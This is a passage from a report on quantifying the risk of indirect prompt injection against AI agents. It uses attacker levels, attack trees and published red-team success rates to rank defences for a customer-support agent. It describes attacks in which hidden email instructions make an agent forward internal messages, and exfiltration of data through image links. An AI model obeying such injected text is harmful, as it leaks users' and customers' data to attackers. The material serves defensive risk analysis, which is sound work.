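# Estimating how the risk to AI agents grows with attacker resources and skill, and allocating defences accordingly

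## What has to be estimated, and why one success rate is not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as an email account, a browser, a database or a command line. Given a task, it calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, sometimes for dozens of steps with nobody watching. Firms use agents to write code, sort mail and answer customers. Much of what an agent reads comes from outside the firm, and anyone who can put text in front of it can try to steer it.

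Potential attackers of an AI agent range from a bored customer to a state. For each kind of attacker it could plausibly face, a firm that deploys an agent needs to estimate how often attacks will come, how likely they are to work and how much they would cost the firm. Without these estimates, it cannot tell which defences are worth buying. Most published tests report only the percentage of attacks that worked in that test.

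### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls as a single stretch of text, and it has no dependable way to tell instructions from data. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as the latest form of an old problem in computer security. An attacker exploits the weakness by preparing an email, a web page or other material that looks ordinary and hiding instructions in it, to make an agent that reads it act for the attacker. Such instructions are usually called an indirect prompt injection.

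Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) describes an email with hidden text telling the reader to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, sends the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to choose a particular victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

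In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who rewords or disguises a request the developer has forbidden until the model complies. In an indirect injection the user is honest, and often the victim, and the attacker never talks to the agent. Results for one kind of attack do not carry over to the other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, so their ratio means little, but a firm that looked only at the direct figure would badly underestimate the risk to its email agent from indirect injection.

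A given flaw in ordinary software is either present or absent, so developers can find it and fix it, but the risk to an AI agent has to be estimated as a probability. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader of the security company Snyk point out that an agent is a probabilistic system with a practically unlimited range of inputs, so nobody can prove it will never make a dangerous tool call. They think one can measure how much effort an attacker has to invest before it does.

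### The running example

Suppose a small firm runs a customer-support agent that reads customer email and web pages, queries the customer database and can send email. The firm fears a leak of customer records. Any figures given for this invented firm are illustrative.

Each of these abilities is normal for a support agent, but the combination is dangerous because the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and has a way to send that data out. A malicious customer's email counts as an indirect injection because the agent works for the firm, so the customer is not its user in the sense above.

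*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assessed a similar case, in which a solo developer who runs a booking platform lets a personal agent called OpenClaw handle support email. The attacker is a malicious customer with little technical skill who wants other customers' records. For the theft to succeed, the attacker's email has to redirect the agent, and the agent then has to get the data out. *MATRA* rated the risk "very high", and it stayed there after the developer confined the agent's command line to a container without network access, because the agent could still send email. The rating fell to "moderate" only after the developer limited the agent to a list of permitted recipients and cleaned the links in its replies. The likelihood of a successful injection stayed high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customer email.

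Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings rest on expert judgement and coarse scales, and suggest calibrating them with data from attack tests. The small firm can use a drop from "very high" to "moderate" to rank the defences, but not to work out whether a defence saves more than it costs. For that it needs numbers, and the most readily available one is the attack success rate.

### What a bare percentage leaves out

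The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that it is better understood as an estimate of an underlying probability than as a property of the model. That probability has no definite value until one specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, what resources and information the attacker has, and how repeated tries are combined into one result. Attack success rates are often compared even when these specifications differ, which the paper likens to judging a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

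The most obvious thing a single success rate leaves out is the number of tries. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a fixed benchmark, a set of attacks written in advance. Within 15 tries, an attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. With a single try, the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1%, which would look close to Opus 5's 15-try rate if the number of tries were not reported.

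Even within a single experiment, the success rate can differ greatly depending on whether one counts tries or scenarios. For the September card, the security company Gray Swan ran its automated attacker, Shade, against Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 tries at each. Shade succeeded in 2.68% of all tries, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The first figure is more relevant to a firm worried about somebody who sends one malicious email and gives up, and the second to a firm that expects a patient attacker.

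Attacker skill changes the success rate even more. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The share of successful tries against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and at least one try succeeded in every scenario. CAISI found a similar gap in earlier tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A fixed benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence in place and changes method to beat it.

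The 90.93% is not a forecast for the small firm either, because both versions of Shade had practised on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic describes the set-up as highly permissive and notes that real attackers usually do not know the target deployment, and that repeated attempts raise their chance of being caught. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge at the other extreme, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate per attempt below roughly 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But that bound covers only attackers like those who took part, and Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

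The results of a larger contest suggest the warning is fair. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. At least one attack succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants had an advantage over a stranger with an email address, because they could see the agent's whole conversation. But they faced a stricter test of success, because an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met set conditions for concealing it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not always more robust, so the firm cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

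A success rate also describes a whole configuration, which may include more than the named model. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its tries against Fable 5.1, but every success came on a request that a safety filter had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Changes to the benchmark can also affect the rate. Opus 5's rate within 15 tries was 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37.

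A success rate also leaves out how much harm a successful attack does. CAISI's average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%. One task was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was mailing out the five largest files in the user's cloud storage, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. The average gives both the same weight. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often than most of the other tasks but would do far more harm, whereas running a malicious program was both likely to work and dangerous. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average to 80% and changed the rates for individual tasks considerably, so an estimate cannot start from one average and correct separately for the number of attempts and the harm done.

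### Risk, and the curve that is wanted

Risk here means frequency times probability times loss. For one class of attacker and one feared event,

expected annual loss = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × loss per success.

Many frameworks, including those of Hofer and colleagues and of Van hamme and colleagues, use two factors, likelihood and impact. It is useful to split likelihood into the frequency of attacks and their chance of success, because these two numbers and the loss come from different sources. Tests of the agent can estimate the chance of success, but not how many attackers will target a small firm or what its customer records are worth. Defences also act on different factors. A filter that tries to recognise attacks lowers the chance of success. An architectural control, meaning a limit on what the agent can do, may leave an injection as likely to succeed but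 reduce the loss, for example by letting the agent look up only one customer's record at a time.

The frequency and the probability have to use the same unit, so if the probability is a rate within 15 tries, the frequency has to count campaigns of 15 tries, not single emails. On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% for one try and 1.0% within 15, so multiplying the number of single emails by 1.0% would overstate the risk tenfold.

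Hofer and colleagues combine success rate and impact into one score. For each attacker goal, they multiply the success rate by 2.5, cap the result at 1, multiply by an impact rating out of 9, and scale the product to run from 0 to 1000. The cap is sensible because an attacker who can retry needs the agent to fail only once, so the difference between 10% and 20% matters more than that between 90% and 100%. But a goal of impact 9 that succeeds 20% of the time scores 500, and so does a goal of impact 4.5 that succeeds every time. The researchers note that a low score can mean either that the model resisted or that the goal had little impact. They also call any such score a lower bound, since it records what their own attacker achieved within its budget. That is acceptable for ranking models, which is their purpose, but a firm deciding what to spend needs to see success rate and impact separately.

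The firm wants a risk curve that plots success probability or expected loss against the attacker's budget or skill. Each published success rate is at best one point on such a curve, measured with one attacker at one level of effort. The firm's decision depends on the shape between the points. If the curve stays near zero up to a large budget and then climbs, the firm can ask whether anyone with that budget would target its customer records. If it climbs even at low budgets or skill levels, bored customers are already a threat. Two agents may have the same success rate in one test but differently shaped curves, and a defence that looks excellent against unskilled attackers may barely reduce the risk from the attackers who cause most of the losses.

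### The order of work

The firm first describes the attackers it may face by budget, skill, access and number. It then draws a tree of the routes by which customer records could leak, and tests the steps with attackers who adapt to the defences in place. It fits curves to the results to show how success grows with attempts, money and skill, and converts them into expected loss per year. It chooses defences last, adding them until the next dollar of protection would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

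Much of this can be done with two tools. An attack tree breaks the feared event into steps, showing which must all succeed and which are alternatives where one is enough. The firm can then test small pieces and find the attacker's easiest route. In a Stackelberg security game, the firm commits to a protection plan, and the attacker sees it and picks the best remaining target. A defence therefore gets credit only for the loss it still prevents after attackers have moved elsewhere.

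## Describing attackers by budget, skill, access and number

The formula for expected annual loss takes one class of attacker at a time, so a firm that uses it has to sort possible attackers into a few classes and attach numbers to each. These classes are called attacker levels, and each groups attackers with similar budget, skill, access and patience.

Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, complain that models of cyber attackers are often little more than labels, such as hackers, organised crime, nation states and "script kiddies" (people who run attack code that others wrote). These labels carry assumptions about motive and resources, and a defender can learn little from them about what the attacker can do. Bruce Schneier makes a better start in *Adversaries*, a chapter of his book *Secrets and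 Lies*, where he sorts attackers by their objectives, access, resources, expertise and attitude to risk.

### Seven parameters

Seven parameters cover most of what a model of attacks on an AI agent needs, and the first five together determine the chance that an attack succeeds. Money pays for computing, email accounts and hired help. Skill determines how good each try is. The number of tries before detection depends on how soon the firm notices and blocks the attacker and how soon the attacker gives up. Access means what the attacker can feed into the system and see coming out. Knowledge of the defence means knowing which filters and limits the firm uses.

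The gain an attacker seeks determines whether an attack is worth the trouble. This gain is not the same as the firm's loss. A thief might get a few hundred dollars for a set of records whose leak makes the firm lose its largest client. The number of attackers affects only how often attacks occur.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attack from similar inputs: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Multiplying the first two gives the attack frequency. When nine security experts estimated how much AI would change each input in one of the models, they disagreed far more about actors, attempts and damage than about the probabilities. Some of that difference is expected because probabilities, unlike counts of actors, cannot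 exceed 1. Still, a firm's estimate of the number of attackers is likely to be among its least reliable.

### The RAND scale of operational capacity

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, provides the most concrete published scale of attackers. It examines what it would take to stop the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and starting position behind an attack.

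| Level | Typical operations | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; experienced hackers attacking at random | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
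| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, state resources |

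An OC level describes an operation, not a person or an organisation. An experienced hacker who sends the same attack to everyone counts as OC1, as does a state that spends a week and a few hundred dollars on a minor target. It is therefore more useful for a defender to ask "would anyone spend a year and $10 million on us?" than "could a state attack us?" RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, a large number that still covers only a short list of targets.

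The budget ceiling rises unevenly, by tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. A group with $20,000 and a group with $900,000 therefore both belong to OC3, though the second has 45 times as much to spend. A firm that estimates one success probability for OC3 is averaging over a wide section of the risk curve.

Dollar figures are also less informative for the most capable attackers. As RAND points out, analysts often rate an attack by what it would cost to develop from nothing, but a state that already has the tools pays only the much smaller cost of reusing them. The same applies to criminal groups that reuse their methods. The budget that matters for one firm is the additional amount an attacker has to spend to target it.

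A firm can use RAND's definitions of attackers, but it needs its own estimates of what they can do. RAND's 2024 report rates the feasibility of 38 ways of stealing model weights for each level of attacker, on a five-point scale, and leaves out prompt injection except where it leads to code execution. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five definitions to the theft of research know-how, but revised the list of attack methods and had experts rate feasibility again. A firm that deploys an agent has to do the same with its own tests. The experts also gave a reason not to dismiss the weakest attackers, OC1. They judged several methods feasible even at that level, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's ability.

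### NIST's ratings of capability, intent and targeting

RAND's scale measures what an attacker could do, but not how much they want to do it or whom they target. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates each adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately, using five levels from very low to very high.

Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what adversaries want and how much they care about being detected. At the two lowest ratings, they want to steal information, deface a site or disrupt a service, and do not care about detection. At the moderate rating, they want a lasting foothold and try to stay hidden. At the highest, they want to cripple a core function of the organisation, and worry about exposing their methods only to the extent that exposure would hinder them.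 Targeting ranges from adversaries with no particular organisation in mind to those who persistently pursue one, using what they have learned from reconnaissance and earlier attacks.

Intent and targeting affect parameters that an attacker's budget doesn't determine. An attacker who doesn't mind being detected may send hundreds of crude emails in an afternoon, while a careful one may send three in a month, which the firm will have more trouble noticing. Targeting affects how much the attacker knows about the defence, since only someone who has picked out this firm will bother to study its filters.

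NIST's capability ratings are hard to use in a calculation. NIST distinguishes "low" capability from "very low" by the words "limited" and "very limited", which two assessors could easily apply differently. It also attaches numbers to the ratings, with moderate running from 21 to 79 on a scale of 100, but it classes such scales as semi-quantitative, meaning that the numbers do not keep their meaning in other contexts. A capability of 50 is therefore not a 50% chance of success, and an attacker rated 80 is not twice as dangerous as one rated 40. RAND's "several weeks and $10,000" is a cruder description, but a testing team can act on it.

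### Attacker profiles for attack trees

An attack tree needs a probability or a cost for each leaf, which is a step at the bottom of the tree. That number depends on both the system and the attacker. Lenin's 2015 thesis, *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, separates the two. The tree describes the system and what each step demands, and an attacker profile describes a given attacker's capabilities. The thesis draws on a 2014 paper by Lenin, Willemson and Sari and on another from the same year by members of TREsPASS, a European research project on security risk. This separation lets a firm assess the same tree against several attackers. When the firm changes the AI agent, it can revise the tree and keep the profiles.

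The work behind the thesis describes two ways of combining an attacker profile with an attack tree. One treats the profile as a set of constraints, so an attacker who lacks the resources for a step cannot take it, and that branch is ruled out. The other borrows item response theory, which educational testers use to relate a pupil's ability to the difficulty of a question. Any attacker can then attempt the step, but the chance of success falls as its difficulty rises relative to the attacker's skill. It makes sense to use both for an AI agent. Logging in to a database fits the constraint approach, since an attacker without a login can't do it. An injection is better modelled as a probability, because even an unskilled attacker sometimes succeeds by luck.

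Van hamme and colleagues use a coarse version of the same idea. They rate the attacker's capability and the skill that a step requires as low, moderate or high, and look up the fit between the two in a table. A low-capability attacker has a high fit with an easy step, a moderate fit with a moderate one and a low fit with a hard one, whereas a high-capability attacker has a high fit with all three. In their case study, a competitor has moderate capability, and an opportunistic outsider ranks between the competitor and the malicious customer. On an easy step, however, all these attackers get the same high rating. Anyone can email a support agent, but tests with weaker and stronger automated attackers have found very different success rates through the same channel. A table like this can show which attackers are able to attempt a step, but a risk curve also needs their success rates.

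Lenin's work also assumes a rational attacker, who won't make an attack that costs more than it brings in. A model can go further and cap the attacker's budget, but Lenin warns that unrealistic limits can make an insecure system appear secure, and recommends budget limits only where there is reliable knowledge of what attackers can do. A small firm rarely has such knowledge, so it should set its caps on the high side and check whether its conclusions change when it raises them.

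### Three levels of access

Researchers who test models against adversaries usually distinguish three levels of access.

An attacker with full access (often called white-box) has the model's weights. They can calculate how a small change to the text would alter the probability of the response they want, and use that to guide their search for text that works. An attacker with access to outputs and scores can only send text and read the response, along with the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. From these, they can tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the last one. An attacker with access to outputs only has to judge what to change from the response alone.

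Someone who emails the support agent has less access than this. They see the agent's reply, if it sends one, but not its reasoning or its database queries. They may not be able to tell whether the agent ignored the hidden instructions, followed them and hit a limit, or never read the email. But an attacker can often practise on a copy first. If the firm uses a model whose weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware has full access to the model, though not to the firm's instructions or data. If it uses a commercial model, the attacker can rent the same one and build a similar agent around it. Practising on a copy costs money but carries no risk that the firm will notice. The firm should therefore record access to the model and access to its own deployment separately.

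A defence that holds against testers with full access will probably hold against weaker attackers who use similar methods. If the defence fails, the firm knows that a successful attack exists, but not whether a stranger with an email account would find it.

### Budget and skill as separate axes

Mateski and colleagues rate attackers on intensity (how far they will go), stealth, time, technical personnel, knowledge and access. They treat funding as a "multiplier" that can strengthen some of these but does not itself determine an attacker's rating. They argue that money is hard to translate into capability, and that spending it can weaken an attacker in other ways, since hiring outside help makes the attacker easier to detect.

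Another reason to describe budget and skill separately for attacks on AI agents is that they work differently. Suppose two attackers have $5,000 each. One copies a known attack and spends the money on accounts to send thousands of variations. The other spends it on rehearsal, then sends one email that is likely to work. A limit on messages from unknown senders would stop most of the first attacker's messages but not the second attacker's email. If the firm described attackers only by budget, it would treat these two as the same and assign the limit a single effect, which would be wrong for both.

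The axes are not independent, because AI tools let attackers buy skill. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent solve a set of hacking challenges for under $20 in total, including some that novices with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved. This weakens assumptions in older scales, such as Mateski and colleagues' assumption that an attacker with only a handful of technical people cannot have a high level of knowledge.

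### How many levels to use

RAND and NIST use five levels, Mateski and colleagues eight, and Van hamme and colleagues three. A short list is easier to apply because the analyst only has to find the closest match. Mateski and colleagues space their levels by orders of magnitude so that an attacker rarely falls halfway between two.

More levels also leave less data for each. Suppose a firm can afford 600 test tries. Spread over eight levels, that is 75 each, and if none of the 75 succeeds, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 4%. With three levels it has 200 tries each, and the same result would put the rate below about 1.5%. (Both figures assume independent tries.)

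Levels that are too broad cause a different error. For example, a level's average success rate might be 10% per try. If every attacker in it has a 10% chance each time, about 79% of them will succeed within 15 tries. If one attacker in ten always succeeds and the others never do, only 10% will. The single-try average is the same in both cases, so a level should contain attackers who are alike enough for one success rate to describe them.

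A reasonable rule is to split a level only when the firm could test the two halves separately and might defend against them differently. OC4 and OC5 meet neither condition for a small firm, which cannot simulate attacks at those levels or afford the defences. Estimates for these levels would also be uncertain, because the experts RAND consulted agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3.

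### Why insiders break the ordering

RAND's levels are cumulative, so an attacker at one level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can. Insiders do not fit this ordering, because a disgruntled employee may have no budget and little technical skill but already has the access that a criminal group would spend months trying to get. RAND places insiders in OC3 because defending robustly against them takes a similar investment to defending against crime syndicates, though it acknowledges that the specific measures only partly overlap.

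That is sensible for planning a security programme, but it distorts a probability estimate. RAND's feasibility score for each method reflects whichever actor in the level is best at it. The combined OC3 scores therefore describe an attacker with both the employee's access and the syndicate's tools, and few such people exist. The scheme of Mateski and colleagues has the opposite problem, because someone with low knowledge and high access matches no row well. Its least capable level has the lowest rating on every attribute, and its most capable level has the highest.

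NIST avoids this by listing ordinary, trusted and privileged insiders as separate types and rating each characteristic independently. An insider needs a profile outside the ladder: little money, modest skill, high access, good knowledge of the defence and very few people. Many routes open to insiders don't involve the agent at all. An employee with a database login can copy the customer records directly, and no defence against prompt injection will stop them. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought former employees could also pose a risk at every level of capacity, including OC1.

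### The three levels in the running example

The small firm with the customer-support agent uses three levels, all of them outsiders. Every entry in the table is illustrative.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A malicious customer or bored stranger | A lone professional who sells data | A criminal group |
| RAND level | OC1 | OC2 | OC3, without insiders |
| NIST capability | Low | Moderate | High |
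| Money | Up to $1,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Time | Days | Weeks | Months |
| Skill | Copies published methods | Adapts published methods | Develops new methods and trains automated attackers |
| Tries before detection | A few | Tens | Hundreds, from many senders |
| Access to the firm's agent | Sends email, sees replies | Also plants text on web pages it reads | As medium, through more channels |
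| Rehearsal | None | Similar agent, outputs only | Similar agent, with scores or full access to a substitute model |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | Guesses from common products | Has studied the defence in place |
| Gain sought | Amusement, a refund, revenge | Records to sell | Extortion, or records from many firms |
| Number of attackers | Many | Fewer | Very few |

The high column can be relevant even to a small firm, because a group that spends $1 million developing an attack on a popular kind of support agent can use it against 1,000 firms, at a cost of $1,000 each. Being small gives the firm some protection against an attack built for it alone, since nobody would spend $1 million to steal records worth a fraction of that, but much less against an attack built for the product it uses.

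The firm leaves out OC4 and OC5. If it began to handle support for a government ministry or a weapons manufacturer, attackers would have more to gain, and the firm would have to reconsider that choice even if the agent stayed the same.

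## Drawing the attack tree and putting numbers on it

For each of its three attacker levels, the small firm needs to estimate the probability that an attack leaks customer records. An attack tree splits this event into steps that a tester can try one at a time, and the firm then combines the steps' probabilities with simple arithmetic. The resulting estimate is easier to check than a direct guess, and easier to update when the agent changes.

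Attack trees come from safety engineering, where fault trees trace how a machine can fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) identifies Weiss's threat logic trees of 1991 as the first version for security and counts more than 30 later approaches, most of which extend Weiss's. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) set out the form that became popular.

### Working upward from the leaves

In Schneier's example, the root of the tree is the attacker's goal, which is to open a safe. Below it are the ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. The analyst assigns values only to the leaves and calculates everything above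 them.

If the steps are independent, probabilities combine like this:

AND: p = p₁ × p₂

OR: p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

The OR rule multiplies the alternatives' chances of failure, because the attacker fails only if every alternative fails. It assumes that the attacker tries all of them. An attacker who picks one route and then gives up has only that route's chance of success.

The attacker's minimum cost at an AND node is the sum of the costs of its steps, and at an OR node it is the cost of the cheapest option. Making one option more expensive therefore raises the minimum at an OR node no further than the cost of the next cheapest option. Schneier uses this rule to test a defence for a safe. Without special equipment, the cheapest way to open the safe is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the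 cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to threaten the person becomes the cheapest option.

The cost of an attack also depends on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires others for each task, and that hours might be a better unit than dollars for a skilled attacker working alone. The minimum cost is rarely informative for an AI agent that reads email from strangers, since anyone can afford to send an email.

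### The support agent's tree

The root of the firm's tree is "customer records leave the company through the agent". For this to happen, the attacker has to hijack the agent, through an email or a web page that it reads, and the hijacked agent has to get the data out. The agent can email the data, or it can write a message containing an image link with the data in the image's web address. If somebody opens that message in a program that loads images automatically, the program sends the data to the attacker's server.

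All the figures in the table are illustrative. Each leaf gives the chance that a step works in one attack, which may include several tries. The bottom half repeats the calculation after the firm adds outbound controls. These restrict what the agent can mail and to whom, and strip image links from its messages.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack by email | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Hijack by web page | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
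| *Hijack by either* | 0.118 | 0.405 | 0.760 |
| Data out by mail | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Data out by image link | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *Data out by either* | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.980 |
| **Root, no controls** | **0.071** | **0.344** | **0.745** |
| Data out by mail, with controls | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Data out by image link, with controls | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| *Data out by either, with controls* | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.440 |
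| **Root, with controls** | **0.005** | **0.059** | **0.334** |
| Risk divided by (before rounding) | 15 | 6 | 2 |

For the medium attacker, the chance of a hijack is 1 − (0.70 × 0.85) = 0.405. The chance of getting the data out is 1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85, so the chance of both is 0.405 × 0.85 = 0.344. If this attacker used only email to get in and only mail to get the data out, the chance would be 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21.

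The controls don't change the hijack rows, so the agent is as easy to hijack as before. They divide a low attacker's chance of success by 15 and a high attacker's by only 2. But the absolute reduction is larger for the high attacker, at 0.41 compared with 0.07, so a firm that looked only at the ratios could wrongly conclude that the controls hardly matter against a criminal group. How much money the controls save depends on how often attackers at each level attack and what a leak costs.

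### Adding the defender to the tree

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, put defences in the same diagram as the attacks. In an attack-defence tree, any attack step can have a countermeasure attached, and the countermeasure can have an attack against it. The attacker gets through a guarded step only if the attack succeeds and the defence fails, so the probability of getting through is the attack's probability of success times one minus the defence's.

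Kordy and colleagues use the example of an attack on a server. An insider needs both a connection to the internal network and a colleague's password, a thief can steal the machine, and an outsider has to get past a firewall. If every action, including the firewall's, has a success probability of 0.4, the insider succeeds with probability 0.16, the thief with 0.4 and the outsider with 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The probability at the root of the tree is 0.617. To find the minimum cost, they first prune any branch that a defence blocks. This removes the outsider's branch, and the cheapest remaining attack is the insider's, at €100 for the connection plus €200 for the password, against €400 for stealing the server. The cost calculation thus treats the firewall as perfect, while the probability calculation treats it as 40% reliable. Defences for AI agents are seldom perfect, so a cost calculation that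 prunes every branch with a filter on it would remove routes that still work.

Kordy and colleagues also show how easy it is to ask a question about such a tree that has no definite answer. For example, "What are the costs?" doesn't specify whose costs, whether to use the minimum or the average, or whether the attacker can use one tool for several steps. If tools are reusable, adding up the costs at an AND node overstates what the attacker has to spend.

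In the firm's tree, the outbound controls are a countermeasure on each of the two exit leaves. On the illustrative figures, they stop 96% of the low attacker's otherwise successful attempts to mail data out, 93% of the medium attacker's and 78% of the high attacker's. For image links, the shares are 90%, 80% and about 63%. A defence node on an AI agent therefore needs a separate effectiveness value for each attacker level, as the attack leaves do, because a single figure would hide these differences.

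### Attackers who compare cost with gain

So far the tree gives the chance of success for somebody who has decided to attack. Some models also calculate whether attacking is worthwhile. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, gave each leaf several values at once and assumed an attacker who wants to make money. As Lenin sets it out, the attacker's expected outcome is

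outcome = −cost + p × (gain − penalty after success) − (1 − p) × (penalty after failure),

where each penalty is already multiplied by the chance of getting caught. At an OR node the attacker takes the alternative with the best outcome. At an AND node the costs add and the probabilities multiply. If the outcome at the root is positive, the organisation is a realistic target.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on the firm costs a medium attacker $1,000 and brings in $5,000 if it works, with an expected penalty of $500 either way. If p is the chance of success, the attacker's expected profit is $5,000 × p − $1,500, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.30. At p = 0.344, the attacker expects to make about $220. With the outbound controls, p is 0.059 and the attacker expects to lose about $1,200, so a rational attacker stays away. In this model, a control can reduce the number of attacks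 as well as their chance of success. The firm should not rely on this deterrent effect, because some attackers, such as a customer who wants revenge, do not calculate the profit. Others, such as a group that reuses one attack against many firms from a country where it fears no arrest, have a cost and a penalty near zero, so almost any chance of success is enough.

The Buldas model lets the attacker choose only one alternative at each OR node. In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Jürgenson and Willemson allowed any combination of steps, including redundant ones, because paying for two ways in can be worth it if either might fail. They proved that the attacker's outcome under their rules is always at least as high as under the earlier ones. An analyst who uses the earlier rules can therefore declare a system safe when it is not. Under the newer rules, computing time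 grows exponentially with the size of the tree, and Lenin reports a practical limit of about 30 leaves. The support agent's tree has four leaves and nine combinations that reach the root, so the firm could check them all by hand.

Both models give the attacker one attempt at each step. Lenin's own model lets the attacker repeat a failed step for as long as the money lasts. For a single step with cost C, success probability p and prize P,

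expected profit = (P − C/p) × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ],

where k is the number of tries the budget covers. C/p is what the attacker would spend on average before succeeding, with no limit on the number of tries, and the square bracket is the chance of at least one success in k independent tries. With Lenin's sample values of a €30 prize, a €2 cost and a success probability of 0.3, one try is worth €7, five tries €19.40, and an unlimited budget €23.30.

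The budget affects how much the attacker profits here, but a step that is profitable for a rich attacker is also profitable for anyone who can afford a single try. Lenin proves the same for two steps where either one is enough. When both steps must succeed, the budget does matter, because the attacker may complete one step and run out of money before completing the other. With the same cost and probability for each step, attacking becomes profitable at a prize of €28.90 if the budget covers two tries, €14.50 if it covers nine and €13.30 if it is unlimited. Lenin concludes that modelling a budget limit is hardly worth the trouble, because once the budget covers a handful of tries, the limit changes whether attacking is profitable only for prizes within a range of a euro or two, and nobody can estimate the prize that precisely.

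That conclusion is sound for Lenin's question of whether a profitable attack exists. But the firm wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed, which depends heavily on the budget. In the same example, the term in square brackets rises from 0.30 with one try to 0.83 with five. The firm can ignore Lenin's advice about budgets and still use the formula, provided it checks whether real tries against an AI agent are roughly independent.

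### Trees that use ratings instead of probabilities

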